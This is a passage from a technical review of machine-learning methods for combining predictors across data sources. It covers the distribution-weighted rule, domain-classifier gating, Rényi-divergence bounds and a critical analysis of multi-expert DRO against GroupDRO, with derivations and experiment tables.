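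The objection in *Multi-Task GRPO* also applies to the weighted bins. Their weights come from the GRPO loss, which can be equally low for problems the model cannot solve and problems it has mastered. In the reported runs, most of the weight went to intermediate bins rather than the hardest one. The gains may therefore come more from training on problems of suitable difficulty than from protection against the worst case.

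## Combining predictors from separate sources: the distribution-weighted rule

The methods described so far train on all the data together, which is sometimes impossible. Hospitals may be able to share their models but not their patient records, and a speech company may no longer have the hundreds of gigabytes of recordings it used to train an old model. Multiple-source adaptation is the problem of combining existing predictors, each trained on a different source, into one that works on any mixture of the sources. A simple rule solves this problem in theory, provided that the sources agree on the correct label for each input.

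### The problem

In *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) consider a learner with $K$ sources. For each source $k$, the learner has the input distribution $P_k$ and an expert $f_k$ whose expected loss on that source is at most $\varepsilon$. The target is a mixture of the sources in unknown proportions $q_1,\dots,q_K$, and the learner has no labelled data from the target. The learner must find a single combination of the experts that has a low loss whatever the proportions are.

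The uncertainty set is the same as in GroupDRO, but the experts are already trained, so the learner chooses only how to combine them. Mansour and colleagues assume that every source labels inputs by the same function. They also assume that the loss never exceeds a limit $M$ and is convex in the prediction, so the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses.

### Why fixed weights fail

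Suppose that source 0 contains only the input $a$, with label 0, and source 1 contains only the input $b$, with label 1. Expert 0 always predicts 0 and expert 1 always predicts 1, so each is perfect on its own source. A fixed average that gives expert 1 the weight $w$ predicts $w$ for both inputs.

| Input | Correct label | Fixed average | Error of fixed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | $w$ | $w$ |
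| $b$ | 1 | $w$ | $1-w$ |

On an even mixture of the two sources, the mean error is $\tfrac12w+\tfrac12(1-w)=\tfrac12$ for every $w$, so knowing that the mixture is even doesn't help. With the squared loss, the mean is at least 1/4.

Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, extend the example to $K$ sources, each with its own input and label. For any fixed weights, some mixture of the sources has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\log K$, which is the loss from giving each of the $K$ labels equal probability.

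### Weighting experts by where the input probably came from

The distribution-weighted rule gives each expert a weight that depends on how likely its source is to produce the input:

$$f_z(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{z_kP_k(x)}{\sum_{j}z_jP_j(x)}\,f_k(x).$$

The numbers $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are non-negative and sum to one. If they were the true proportions of the sources, the fraction would be, by Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ came from source $k$. Suppose source 1 produces an input with probability 0.08 and source 2 produces it with probability 0.02. Expert 1 then gets 80% of the weight if $z_1=z_2$, and 50% if $z=(0.2,\,0.8)$.

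In the two-point example, source 1 never produces $a$, so the rule gives expert 0 all the weight on $a$. It also gives expert 1 all the weight on $b$, so the error is zero for any positive $z$. The choice of $z$ matters only for inputs that more than one source can produce.

If the learner knows the proportions $q$, setting $z=q$ is enough. Write $P_q(x)=\sum_kq_kP_k(x)$ for the probability of an input under the mixture, and $\ell(f(x))$ for the loss of a prediction. Convexity gives

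$$\sum_xP_q(x)\,\ell(f_q(x))\ \le\ \sum_xP_q(x)\sum_k\frac{q_kP_k(x)}{P_q(x)}\,\ell(f_k(x))\ =\ \sum_kq_k\sum_xP_k(x)\,\ell(f_k(x))\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

The factor $P_q(x)$ cancels, which leaves the average of the losses that the experts have on their own sources.

### One rule for every mixture

When the proportions are unknown, using equal values of $z$ guarantees only a loss of at most $K\varepsilon$. Mansour and colleagues show that losses of this order can occur, and that with two sources the loss can reach $2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$.

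An example with $\varepsilon=0.1$ attains this value. Source 1 produces the input $x_1$ 90% of the time and $x_2$ otherwise. Source 2 produces $x_1$ 10% of the time and $x_3$ otherwise. Expert 1 is right on $x_1$ and wrong on $x_2$, while expert 2 is wrong on $x_1$ and right on $x_3$, so each has a loss of 0.1 on its own source.

| $z_1$ | Weight of expert 2 on $x_1$ | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 |
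|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.000 |

As $z_1$ approaches 1, the larger loss approaches 0.1. The main theorem of Mansour and colleagues shows that, for any $\delta>0$, there is always some $z$ that gives a loss of at most $\varepsilon+\delta$ on every mixture of the sources.

The proof looks for a $z$ that makes the losses on the sources nearly equal. Let $L_k(z)$ be the loss of the rule on source $k$, let $c$ be a small positive constant, and consider the update

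$$z_k\ \leftarrow\ \frac{z_kL_k(z)+c/K}{\sum_jz_jL_j(z)+c}.$$

Apart from the effect of $c$, this raises the weight of sources with above-average loss, much as GroupDRO does. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous update of this kind leaves at least one $z$ unchanged. (To make the update continuous, the proof adds a small multiple of the uniform distribution to the densities.) At that point,

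$$L_k(z)=\gamma+c-\frac{c}{Kz_k},\qquad\text{where}\quad \gamma=\sum_jz_jL_j(z).$$

Therefore, no source's loss exceeds the weighted average $\gamma$ by more than $c$. Sources with substantial weight have almost equal losses, while a source with a tiny weight may have a lower loss, as source 2 does in the table.

We still have to show that $\gamma$ is small. By definition, $\gamma$ is the rule's loss on a mixture with proportions $z$. The rule uses the same $z$, so the argument for known proportions applies, and $\gamma$ is at most $\varepsilon$ plus a small term from the added uniform distribution. The loss on every source is therefore at most slightly above $\varepsilon$, and so is the loss on every mixture.

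A fixed average can also have equal losses on all sources. In the two-point example, $w=\tfrac12$ gives an error of 1/2 on both sources. The proof fails for fixed averages only in its last step, because a fixed average's loss on the matching mixture can be large.

Therefore, if the sources share one labelling function and each has a good expert, combining the experts doesn't have to involve the trade-off between groups described earlier.

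However, the right $z$ depends on the labelling function, which the learner knows only through the experts. There may be several labelling functions for which every expert has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on its own source. If the loss obeys the triangle inequality, any two of these functions differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on any mixture, so a single $z$ can guarantee a loss of at most $3\varepsilon+\delta$ for all of them.

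### Finding the weights

Brouwer's theorem proves that a suitable $z$ exists but gives no practical way to compute it. In their experiments, Mansour and colleagues used the true proportions of the test data, which a real system would not know. Hoffman and colleagues gave an algorithm for the squared loss in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) and extended it to cross-entropy in the 2018 paper. It solves

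$$\min_z\ \max_k\ \Big\{L_k(z)-\sum_jz_jL_j(z)\Big\}.$$

The largest loss can't be below the weighted average, so the objective is never negative, and the theorem implies that some $z$ brings it as close to zero as desired. The problem isn't convex, but each expression in braces is the difference of two convex functions. At each step, the algorithm replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current $z$ and solves the resulting convex problem. It could stop at a point that isn't the global solution, but the user can detect this by checking whether the objective is near zero. In tests on artificial data, the objective reached zero from every starting point the researchers tried.

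Computing the losses requires labels or a substitute for them. For images of digits, Hoffman and colleagues used 200 labelled examples from each source. For product reviews, they trained a simple language model on each source, generated 10,000 sentences from each model, and used the experts' predictions in place of labels.

### Experiments on reviews and images

The review data come from four categories of Amazon products, with 2,000 reviews in each. The task is to predict a review's 1-to-5 rating from its word counts. The table shows mean squared errors from Hoffman and colleagues, averaged over ten runs.

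| Predictor | Kitchen | DVDs | Books | Electronics | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen expert | 1.46 | 2.20 | 2.29 | 1.69 | 1.91 |
| DVD expert | 2.12 | 1.78 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Book expert | 2.18 | 2.01 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 2.04 |
| Electronics expert | 1.69 | 2.31 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| Equal average | 1.62 | 1.84 | 1.86 | 1.62 | 1.74 |
| Distribution-weighted | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.72 | 1.49 | 1.61 |

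The rule matched the best expert in each category without knowing which category a review came from. Its error on all four categories together was also lower than the 1.82 of an adaptation method that used unlabelled target data to train a new predictor for each target.

The digit data consist of colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View and two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The figures for these data are accuracies in per cent.

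| Predictor | House numbers | MNIST | USPS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number expert | 92.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 84.2 |
| MNIST expert | 15.7 | 99.2 | 79.7 | 41.0 |
| USPS expert | 16.7 | 62.3 | 96.6 | 32.9 |
| Equal average | 75.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 80.7 |
| Distribution-weighted | 91.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| One network, pooled data | 90.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 93.3 |

On the house-number source, equal averaging scored almost 17 points lower than that source's own expert, and the distribution-weighted rule recovered nearly all of this loss. The rule performed about as well as one network trained on the pooled data, so its advantage here is that it doesn't require pooling the data. On Office, a set of 4,110 images of office objects from three sources, the rule did slightly better than the pooled network, with an average accuracy of 84.7% across the test mixtures, compared with 83.6%,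 and 75.2% on the hardest source, compared with 72.1%.

These tests are fairly easy for the rule because every test example came from one of the training sources. They cover changes in the proportions of the sources but not new domains. The house numbers are also easy to tell apart from the handwritten digits, which are in greyscale. In the review experiments with two sources, Hoffman and colleagues found that using the true proportions as $z$ almost always performed the same as using the learned $z$, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the densities. The pooled network used ordinary training, so the results don't show whether the rule would beat GroupDRO. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, noted that it compared the method with only a few baselines although many other approaches existed.

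### Replacing densities with a domain classifier

The rule requires the probability of each input under each source, which is hard to estimate for images or long texts. For the digits, Hoffman and colleagues took features from the experts' networks and applied kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each training example. They argued that rough estimates were enough because the densities only have to indicate the relative importance of the sources.

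Later results show that poor density estimates can remove the rule's advantage. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, repeated the review experiment with kernel density estimates. The rule's error on all four categories was 1.65, the same as for equal averaging, and its error on DVDs was 1.88, compared with 1.75 for equal averaging.

Their alternative trains a classifier to predict which source an input came from. This needs only unlabelled inputs from each source. If the classifier sees equally many inputs from each source and gives source $k$ the probability $\pi_k(x)$, Bayes' rule implies that $P_k(x)$ is proportional to $\pi_k(x)$ times a factor that is the same for every source. The common factor cancels, which leaves

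$$f_z(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{z_k\pi_k(x)}{\sum_jz_j\pi_j(x)}\,f_k(x).$$

The classifier acts as a gate. It is trained to predict which source an input came from while the experts stay fixed, whereas Jacobs and colleagues trained their gate and experts together on labelled examples.

With the domain classifier, the error on reviews fell to 1.59 for all four categories and 1.76 for DVDs. On the digits, average accuracy over seven test sets rose from 94.7% to 95.4%. Accuracy on each source matched that of its own expert to one decimal place, so the classifier probably identified the source almost every time. The comparison on digits slightly favours the new method, because the new method used 1,000 labelled examples from each source to find $z$, while the older figures came from the experiment with 200.

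Cortes and colleagues constructed an artificial example that shows why density estimation can fail. It has two one-dimensional sources with both broad and narrow peaks. Kernel density estimation used one bump width for all the peaks, and near zero, where the sources overlap, it misidentified the more likely source. A domain classifier with a single threshold was about 100% accurate.

The theory also favours the classifier when there are few sources. Leaving aside estimation errors, its bound on the loss is $K\varepsilon$, while the bound for kernel density estimates is $\varepsilon^{1/4}M^{3/4}$. With three sources, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $M=1$, these bounds are 0.03 and 0.32. The classifier's bound also improves with the total number of unlabelled examples, whereas the kernel density bound depends on the number per source. But because of the factor $K$, the classifier's bound no longer matches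 the original theorem, and in this example it would exceed the kernel density bound above about 31 sources.

Some recent methods combine experts more simply. *Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Multisource Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses the most confident expert's prediction. This would not solve the two-point example, where both experts predict with full confidence on every input. *Autonomous Source Knowledge Selection in Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2025) combines selected source models with fixed weights, then adapts the result on unlabelled target data using labels guessed by a pretrained model such as CLIP. The adaptation may correct errors caused by the fixed weights, but it requires target data. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) extends the theory to generative models, which a later section covers.

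### Targets outside the mixtures

A domain classifier has to divide its probability among the known sources even when an input resembles none of them. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2009), bound the loss on such targets. They measure the distance from a target distribution $P_T$ to a mixture $Q$ by

$$d_\alpha(P_T\,\|\,Q)=\Big[\sum_x\frac{P_T(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac1{\alpha-1}},\qquad \alpha>1.$$

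This is the exponential of the Rényi divergence, and it equals 1 if the two distributions are the same. For $\alpha=2$, it is the average of $P_T(x)/Q(x)$ over the target's inputs. As $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the largest value of this ratio. If $d_\alpha$ is the distance to the nearest mixture, the rule's loss on the target is at most

$$\big[d_\alpha\,(\varepsilon+\delta)\big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

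For very large $\alpha$, the bound is the largest ratio times $(\varepsilon+\delta)$. If no input is more than three times as likely in the target as in some mixture, the loss is at most about $3\varepsilon$, which is 0.03 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. If only the average ratio is known to be 3, the bound for the same $\varepsilon$ and $M=1$ is much weaker, at $\sqrt{0.03}\approx0.17$.

In the earlier cow example, 90% of the photographs from one source and 80% from the other showed cows on grass, compared with 10% at the seaside. The nearest mixture has 20% of its cows off grass, and the seaside has 90%, so the largest ratio is 4.5. If the photographs differ in no other way, the loss at the seaside is at most about $4.5\varepsilon$. However, if the seaside photographs show sand and neither source contains any, the ratio is infinite and the bound does not limit the loss.

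Mansour and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight. If all sources and experts are identical, any reasonable rule returns the same predictor, and its loss comes close to the bound on a target that contains more of the inputs where it fails. A better combining rule therefore can't remove the dependence on distance.

The rule can help even when the target is not a mixture of the sources, provided the sources together cover it. In one test, the target had four equally common clusters of points, and two sources each contained three of them, with a different one missing from each. No mixture of the sources reproduces the target, but an even mixture comes within a factor of 1.5. Each linear expert misclassified the points in at least one quadrant, while the rule could use whichever expert suited each quadrant. In another test, the rule combined experts from two categories of Amazon reviews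 and predicted ratings in two other categories better than either expert alone.

Errors in the density estimates enter the bound in a similar way. The estimate for a source must not give much probability to inputs that the source rarely produces, because the expert's low loss on that source is no evidence of how it performs on those inputs. The estimates must also cover the inputs that the target produces.

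### When sources disagree about the label

The discussion so far assumes that an input has the same correct label, or the same label probabilities, in every source. Under concept shift, two hospitals may label the same scan by different criteria, and a gate whose only input is the scan can't determine which hospital's criteria apply.

Hoffman and colleagues allow random labels and let their probabilities differ between sources. The bound for regression then replaces $\varepsilon$ with

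$$\varepsilon_T=\max_k\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim P_k}\Big[d_\alpha\big(P_T(\cdot|x)\,\|\,P_k(\cdot|x)\big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]\Big)^{\frac1\alpha}\varepsilon^{\frac{\alpha-1}\alpha}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

Here $P_k(\cdot|x)$ is the probability distribution over labels for input $x$ in source $k$, and $P_T(\cdot|x)$ is the one in the target. If the source and target distributions agree, the distance is 1 and $\varepsilon_T$ approaches $\varepsilon$ as $\alpha$ grows. If no label is more than twice as likely in the target as in any source for the same input, $\varepsilon_T$ is at most about $2\varepsilon$. If a label occurs for some input in the target but never occurs for that input in one of the sources, $\varepsilon_T$ can be infinite.

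Hoffman and colleagues state in the published paper that this version assumes all possible targets have the same label probabilities. Mixtures of sources with different label probabilities violate this assumption, because their label probabilities change with the proportions. A more general theorem uses a fixed set of reference probabilities. Suppose each label's reference probability is at most $c_1$ times its probability under any source, and its probability under any target is at most $c_2$ times its reference probability. For large $\alpha$, the bound is then about $c_1c_2\varepsilon$.

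The table applies this to two sources with the same inputs but opposite label probabilities. The experts predict the probability of label 1, the loss is the squared error, and the reference gives each label a probability of 50%.

| Probability of label 1 in the two sources | Each expert's loss on its own source | Bound for any mixture | Lowest possible worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
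| 90% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The loss can't exceed 1 here, so the bound in the last row is almost uninformative. The last column is the same in every row because the best choice without knowing the source is 0.5, however good the experts are, as in the earlier example with one prediction for two groups.

For classification, one version of the theorem uses a rule that weights each expert's probability for a label by how likely that expert's source is to produce the input and label together. This version guarantees a loss of at most $\varepsilon+\delta$ on every mixture, even if the sources disagree, but the resulting scores need not sum to one. Suppose source 1 always assigns label 1 to an input and source 2 always assigns it label 2. The rule then gives both labels a score of 1, so the cross-entropy is zero whichever label is correct, even though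 the scores don't favor either label. Rescaling the scores to sum to one gives each label 0.5 and a loss of $\log2\approx0.69$. With $K$ sources, the loss after rescaling can reach $\log K$, no better than with fixed weights. Rescaling preserves the guarantee if the sources agree on the label probabilities and every combination of input and label has at least some minimum probability.

A learner with data from the target could estimate which source to follow, but having to estimate this can also reduce accuracy. In a related setting, *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) shows that a learner with one source can decide whether to use it without significant loss of accuracy. With two sources, some loss is unavoidable, because a learner that must do well whichever source is closer to the target has to identify the closer one from the data.

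## One head per domain: multi-expert DRO

The distribution-weighted rule combines experts that already exist. A team that holds all the data can instead train its experts together and prepare each one for inputs from the other domains. Jeong and colleagues' method for this, multi-expert DRO (MEDRO), gives every training domain its own head on top of shared features. In their tests, MEDRO usually beats GroupDRO by a few points. They attribute the gain to a larger uncertainty set, but the derivation below shows that the larger set can't explain the gain on its own.

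### Every head on every domain

Let $\phi$ be the network that turns an input into features, and let $\omega_i$ be the head for domain $i$. The loss of head $i$ on data from domain $j$ is

$$R_{ij}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_j}\big[\ell(\omega_i(\phi(x)),y)\big].$$

With three hospitals, there are nine such losses. Three measure a head on scans from its own hospital, and the other six measure a head on scans from another hospital. Jeong and colleagues give an example from Waterbirds, where a head for land backgrounds may rely on the forest, so its loss could rise sharply if it mistakenly received a picture taken at sea.

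For $m$ domains, MEDRO solves

$$\min_{\phi,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m}\ \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_{ii}+\gamma\max_{i,j}R_{ij}\Big\}.$$

The sum is the specialisation term, which keeps each head good on its own domain. The maximum penalises the worst pairing of a head with a domain, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of that penalty. The same researchers had already evaluated domain-specific heads on all domains in a six-page paper for a July 2025 conference, published as *Domain Generalization Through Domain-Expert Risk Assessment* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2026).

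### What the heads learn in a small case

The earlier example with a single prediction shows how the two terms interact. The correct output is always 0 in group A and always 1 in group B, and the loss is the squared error. Head A predicts $a$ and head B predicts $b$. For $\gamma\le2$ the solution is

$$a=\frac{\gamma}{2+\gamma},\qquad b=1-a,$$

and for larger $\gamma$ both heads predict 0.5.

The table gives each group's loss under several ways of using the heads. In the last two columns, the input carries a signal that indicates the right group 80% of the time. The system either uses only the indicated group's head or blends the heads with weights of 80% and 20%.

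| $\gamma$ | Heads | Right head | Wrong head | Equal average | Follow the signal | Blend by the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 or more | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, $\gamma$ acts like an assumed rate of misrouting. The objective trains the heads for a system that picks the wrong one with probability $\gamma/(2+\gamma)$, or 20% at $\gamma=0.5$. Setting $\gamma=0.5$ is best for a system that uses only one head at a time. A system that blends the heads in the right proportions does best with fully specialised heads, because those proportions already account for the signal's errors. Equal averaging gives the same loss as GroupDRO in every row.

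### The training loop

MEDRO keeps a weight $\lambda_{ij}$ for every pair of head and domain, starting with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch from each domain and compute the loss of every head on it.
2. Multiply each $\lambda_{ij}$ by $\exp(\eta_\Lambda R_{ij})$, where $\eta_\Lambda$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on $\sum_iR_{ii}+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}R_{ij}$, which changes the heads and the shared features.

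Suppose there are two domains and $\eta_\Lambda=1$. If head 1 has losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on domains 1 and 2, and head 2 has losses of 0.7 and 0.3, the four weights move from 0.25 each to 0.16, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.19, in the same order. With $\gamma=0.5$, the gradient step multiplies head 1's loss on its own domain by 1.08 and its loss on the other domain by 0.18.

With few domains, the extra heads add little computation, because they are small and the network computes each batch's features only once. Jeong and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the optimum at a rate of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, as GroupDRO does. The bound depends on the number of weights through $\log(m^2)$, which is only twice $\log m$. As with GroupDRO, the proof assumes a loss that is convex in the parameters, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

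### Answering without a domain label

An input's domain is unknown at test time, so the default is to average the heads' logits (the class scores that a softmax turns into probabilities). Averaging requires no further training.

The alternative is a gate that computes the heads' weights $\alpha_i(x)$ from the features $\phi(x)$, so that the system outputs

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,\omega_i(\phi(x)).$$

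Jeong and colleagues train the gate after the heads, on a held-out validation set with domain labels. They didn't train everything together because they expected that to complicate the optimisation. The paper doesn't specify whether the gate learns to predict the domain or the class. If it predicts the domain, it closely resembles the domain classifier of Cortes and colleagues, applied to logits.

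### Averaged linear heads are one linear head

When the heads are linear, averaging removes them altogether. Let head $i$ compute $W_i\phi(x)+b_i$. Then

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(W_i\phi(x)+b_i\big)=\bar W\phi(x)+\bar b,$$

where $\bar W$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of the heads' parameters. A developer could therefore average the parameters once, delete the $m$ heads and deploy an ordinary network with one last layer, and every prediction would stay the same. The heads can influence the result only by changing what the features and the averaged parameters become during training.

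A gate avoids this collapse because its weights depend on the input. For example, if two heads output $z$ and $-z$ for a single feature $z$, their average is zero everywhere. A gate that uses the first head for positive $z$ and the second for negative $z$ outputs $|z|$, which no single linear head can produce.

Experiments on a different method fit this calculation. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained many heads on the frozen features of an ERM network. An ensemble of linear heads did about as well as ordinary last-layer retraining. They then tried heads that classify an input by its distance to learned points in feature space, and averaged the heads' probabilities instead of their logits, so the ensemble doesn't reduce to a single linear head. Each head learned from a different random subset, and a penalty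 discouraged the heads from learning similar points. Worst-group accuracy improved steadily up to about 15 heads, and these ensembles beat the linear ones on every dataset compared.

### More pairs, the same optimum

MEDRO has $m^2$ weights instead of GroupDRO's $m$, which Jeong and colleagues describe as enlarging the uncertainty set. But a weight on the pair $(i,j)$ still applies to data from domain $j$, so the additional pairs add new choices of head for the same data but no new distributions of inputs and labels.

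The following argument, which is not in the MEDRO paper, compares MEDRO's worst-case term with GroupDRO, assuming the same feature network and type of head and no penalty on the parameters. Let $V$ be the lowest worst-domain loss GroupDRO can reach with one head.

- MEDRO can reach $V$. If every head is a copy of GroupDRO's best head, $R_{ij}$ depends only on the domain $j$, and the largest of the losses is $V$.
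- MEDRO can't go below $V$. Any one of its heads, together with the features, is a model that GroupDRO could have chosen, so that head has a loss of at least $V$ on some domain. The maximum over all heads is at least as large.

Minimising $\max_{i,j}R_{ij}$ alone therefore gives the same optimal value as GroupDRO, for convex and non-convex losses and any number of domains. The paper proves half of this result, that GroupDRO's solution is available to MEDRO, and presents it as evidence that MEDRO is more general. It also states that MEDRO reduces to GroupDRO when the mismatched pairs have no weight, but this also requires identical heads, because separate heads could each fit their own domain.

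Any difference between the two methods must come from the specialisation term or from the path training takes. For averaged linear heads, the specialisation term can't lower the worst-domain training loss below $V$ either, since GroupDRO could also have chosen the averaged model, but it can raise that loss. If noise with variance 0.3 is added to group B, as in the earlier example, and $\gamma=0.5$, MEDRO's heads predict about 0.28 and 0.90. Their average of 0.59 has a loss of 0.35 on A and 0.47 on B, while GroupDRO predicts 0.65 and has a loss of 0.42 on both.

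MEDRO could still do better than GroupDRO on test data. Its specialised heads may help the shared features generalise better, or GroupDRO's training may stop short of its optimum. Only experiments can support these claims about training.

### Which subsets get a head?

The paper is ambiguous about what counts as a domain in the image tests. Its dataset summary lists two backgrounds for Waterbirds and two genders for CelebA, but its training settings list four groups for each dataset, one for each combination of class and attribute.

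The two readings describe quite different methods. With one head per background, the land domain of Waterbirds contains 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so a head that always predicted "landbird" would be wrong on only 1.6% of it. MEDRO would then protect average performance on each background instead of performance on the small group of waterbirds on land, and its objective would no longer contain the four-group version of GroupDRO.

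With one head per group, each head's own data all have the same label. A head can therefore bring its loss on those data almost to zero by predicting that label for every image. The specialisation term then doesn't train the heads to recognise birds, and only the mismatched pairs make them use the image.

Jeong and colleagues' test of $\gamma$ gives indirect evidence for four heads. They varied $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 100, and average accuracy rose as $\gamma$ increased to about 1. We would expect this if heads trained with a tiny $\gamma$ gave nearly constant answers, whereas heads for whole backgrounds should be accurate on most images even with a tiny $\gamma$.

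The iWildCam data have 243 training cameras, which gives 59,049 pairs of head and camera. The algorithm needs data from every domain at each step, but the reported batch size is 16, so one batch can cover at most 3,888 of the pairs. The paper doesn't explain how training handled the rest. It reports that stable training required a step size of 0.0001 for the weights instead of the usual 0.01. With one linear head per camera on ResNet50's 2,048 features, the heads would have about 91 million parameters for the 182 classes, several times as many as the rest of the network. Averaging would reduce them to a single head with fewer than 400,000 parameters.

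### CelebA and Waterbirds

For a direct comparison, Jeong and colleagues used the same strongly regularised setup as Sagawa and colleagues and ran each method five times. They evaluated the model from the last epoch. The table gives accuracies in per cent with the standard deviation across runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ERM | GroupDRO | MEDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Worst group | 39.2 ± 2.1 | 85.7 ± 2.2 | 89.4 ± 1.2 |
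| CelebA | Average | 95.9 ± 0.1 | 93.7 ± 0.3 | 92.2 ± 0.8 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 23.5 ± 3.8 | 84.1 ± 2.4 | 86.3 ± 1.9 |
| Waterbirds | Average | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 96.1 ± 1.3 | 94.2 ± 1.8 |

The gain of 3.7 points on CelebA is a little over three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. On Waterbirds the spreads overlap, and the gain of 2.2 points is only 1.6 times its standard error. MEDRO also lost between one and two points of average accuracy on each dataset, so part of its gain may come from trading away average accuracy, as Seo and Han did by rescaling a trained model's class scores.

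The comparison also favours MEDRO because Jeong and colleagues picked $\gamma=0.5$ from a sensitivity test on these same two datasets but left GroupDRO at its original settings. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 88.9% on CelebA and 91.4% on Waterbirds with GroupDRO by tuning it and adjusting for group size. MEDRO's result is about the same on CelebA and five points lower on Waterbirds.

The scale of the objective may matter too. GroupDRO's weights on the losses sum to one, whereas MEDRO's sum to $m+\gamma$, or 4.5 with four heads and $\gamma=0.5$. If the code follows the published algorithm, the same parameter penalty is 4.5 times weaker relative to the losses in MEDRO, and gradient steps on the losses are larger. Regularisation strongly affected GroupDRO in this same setup, so a fair test would also rescale the penalty and the learning rate.

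The test of $\gamma$ also bears on the cause of the gain. Worst-group accuracy peaked at $\gamma = 0.5$ and declined for larger values. If the gain came from the worst case over all pairs, giving it more weight shouldn't lower accuracy. The decline fits the derivation, but a larger $\gamma$ also makes the penalty relatively weaker, which could explain the decline too.

For the other test, they added a penalty on the differences between the heads,

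$$C\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\omega_i-\bar\omega\|^2,$$

where $\bar\omega$ is the average head. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% at $C=0.001$ to 83.9% once $C$ reached 1,000, close to GroupDRO's 84.1%. Jeong and colleagues read this as a continuous path from MEDRO to GroupDRO. With identical heads, however, the objective becomes the sum of all domain losses plus $\gamma$ times the largest, which is a mixture of balanced training and GroupDRO.

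This is still the most direct evidence that separate heads help. The deployed model has one effective head at every value of $C$, so any benefit must come from training the features to serve several heads at once. The 2.4-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs, and the test covers only one dataset.

### SubpopBench and the multi-head control

On SubpopBench, Jeong and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ at 1 and added a control with as many heads as MEDRO, averaged in the same way. Each of the control's heads minimises the ordinary GroupDRO objective, and the heads differ only in their random starting values. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

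| Dataset | GroupDRO | Multi-head control | MEDRO | MEDRO with gate | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| CelebA | 89.0 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 91.1 | 86.5 |
| CivilComments | 70.6 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| MultiNLI | 76.0 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| MetaShift | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 84.1 |
| NICO++ | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 42.7 |
| CheXpert | 74.5 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
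| Living17 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 | 29.8 |
| **Mean** | **67.4** | **67.8** | **69.5** | **70.0** | **69.3** |

MEDRO beats the control on all eight datasets. The spreads overlap on most of them, but the mean difference of 1.7 points is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise. Having several heads is not enough to explain the result.

The control removes both the mismatched pairs and the specialisation term, so it cannot show which of them produces the gain. Jeong and colleagues attribute the gain to the mismatched pairs. One could test this by keeping the specialisation term and combining it with ordinary GroupDRO on the averaged head. If that matched MEDRO, the $m^2$ pairs would be unnecessary.

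MEDRO's lead over LISA is 0.2 points, well below its standard error, and each method is ahead on four datasets. Reweighting with fixed weights averages 68.7%. All these methods used group labels both to train and to choose their settings. The paper calls choosing settings this way oracle selection, and does not make clear whether test or validation accuracy was used to choose among MEDRO's 16 trial configurations. It has no results for MEDRO when developers must choose a model without group labels, the condition under which LISA lost all its advantage over ERM.

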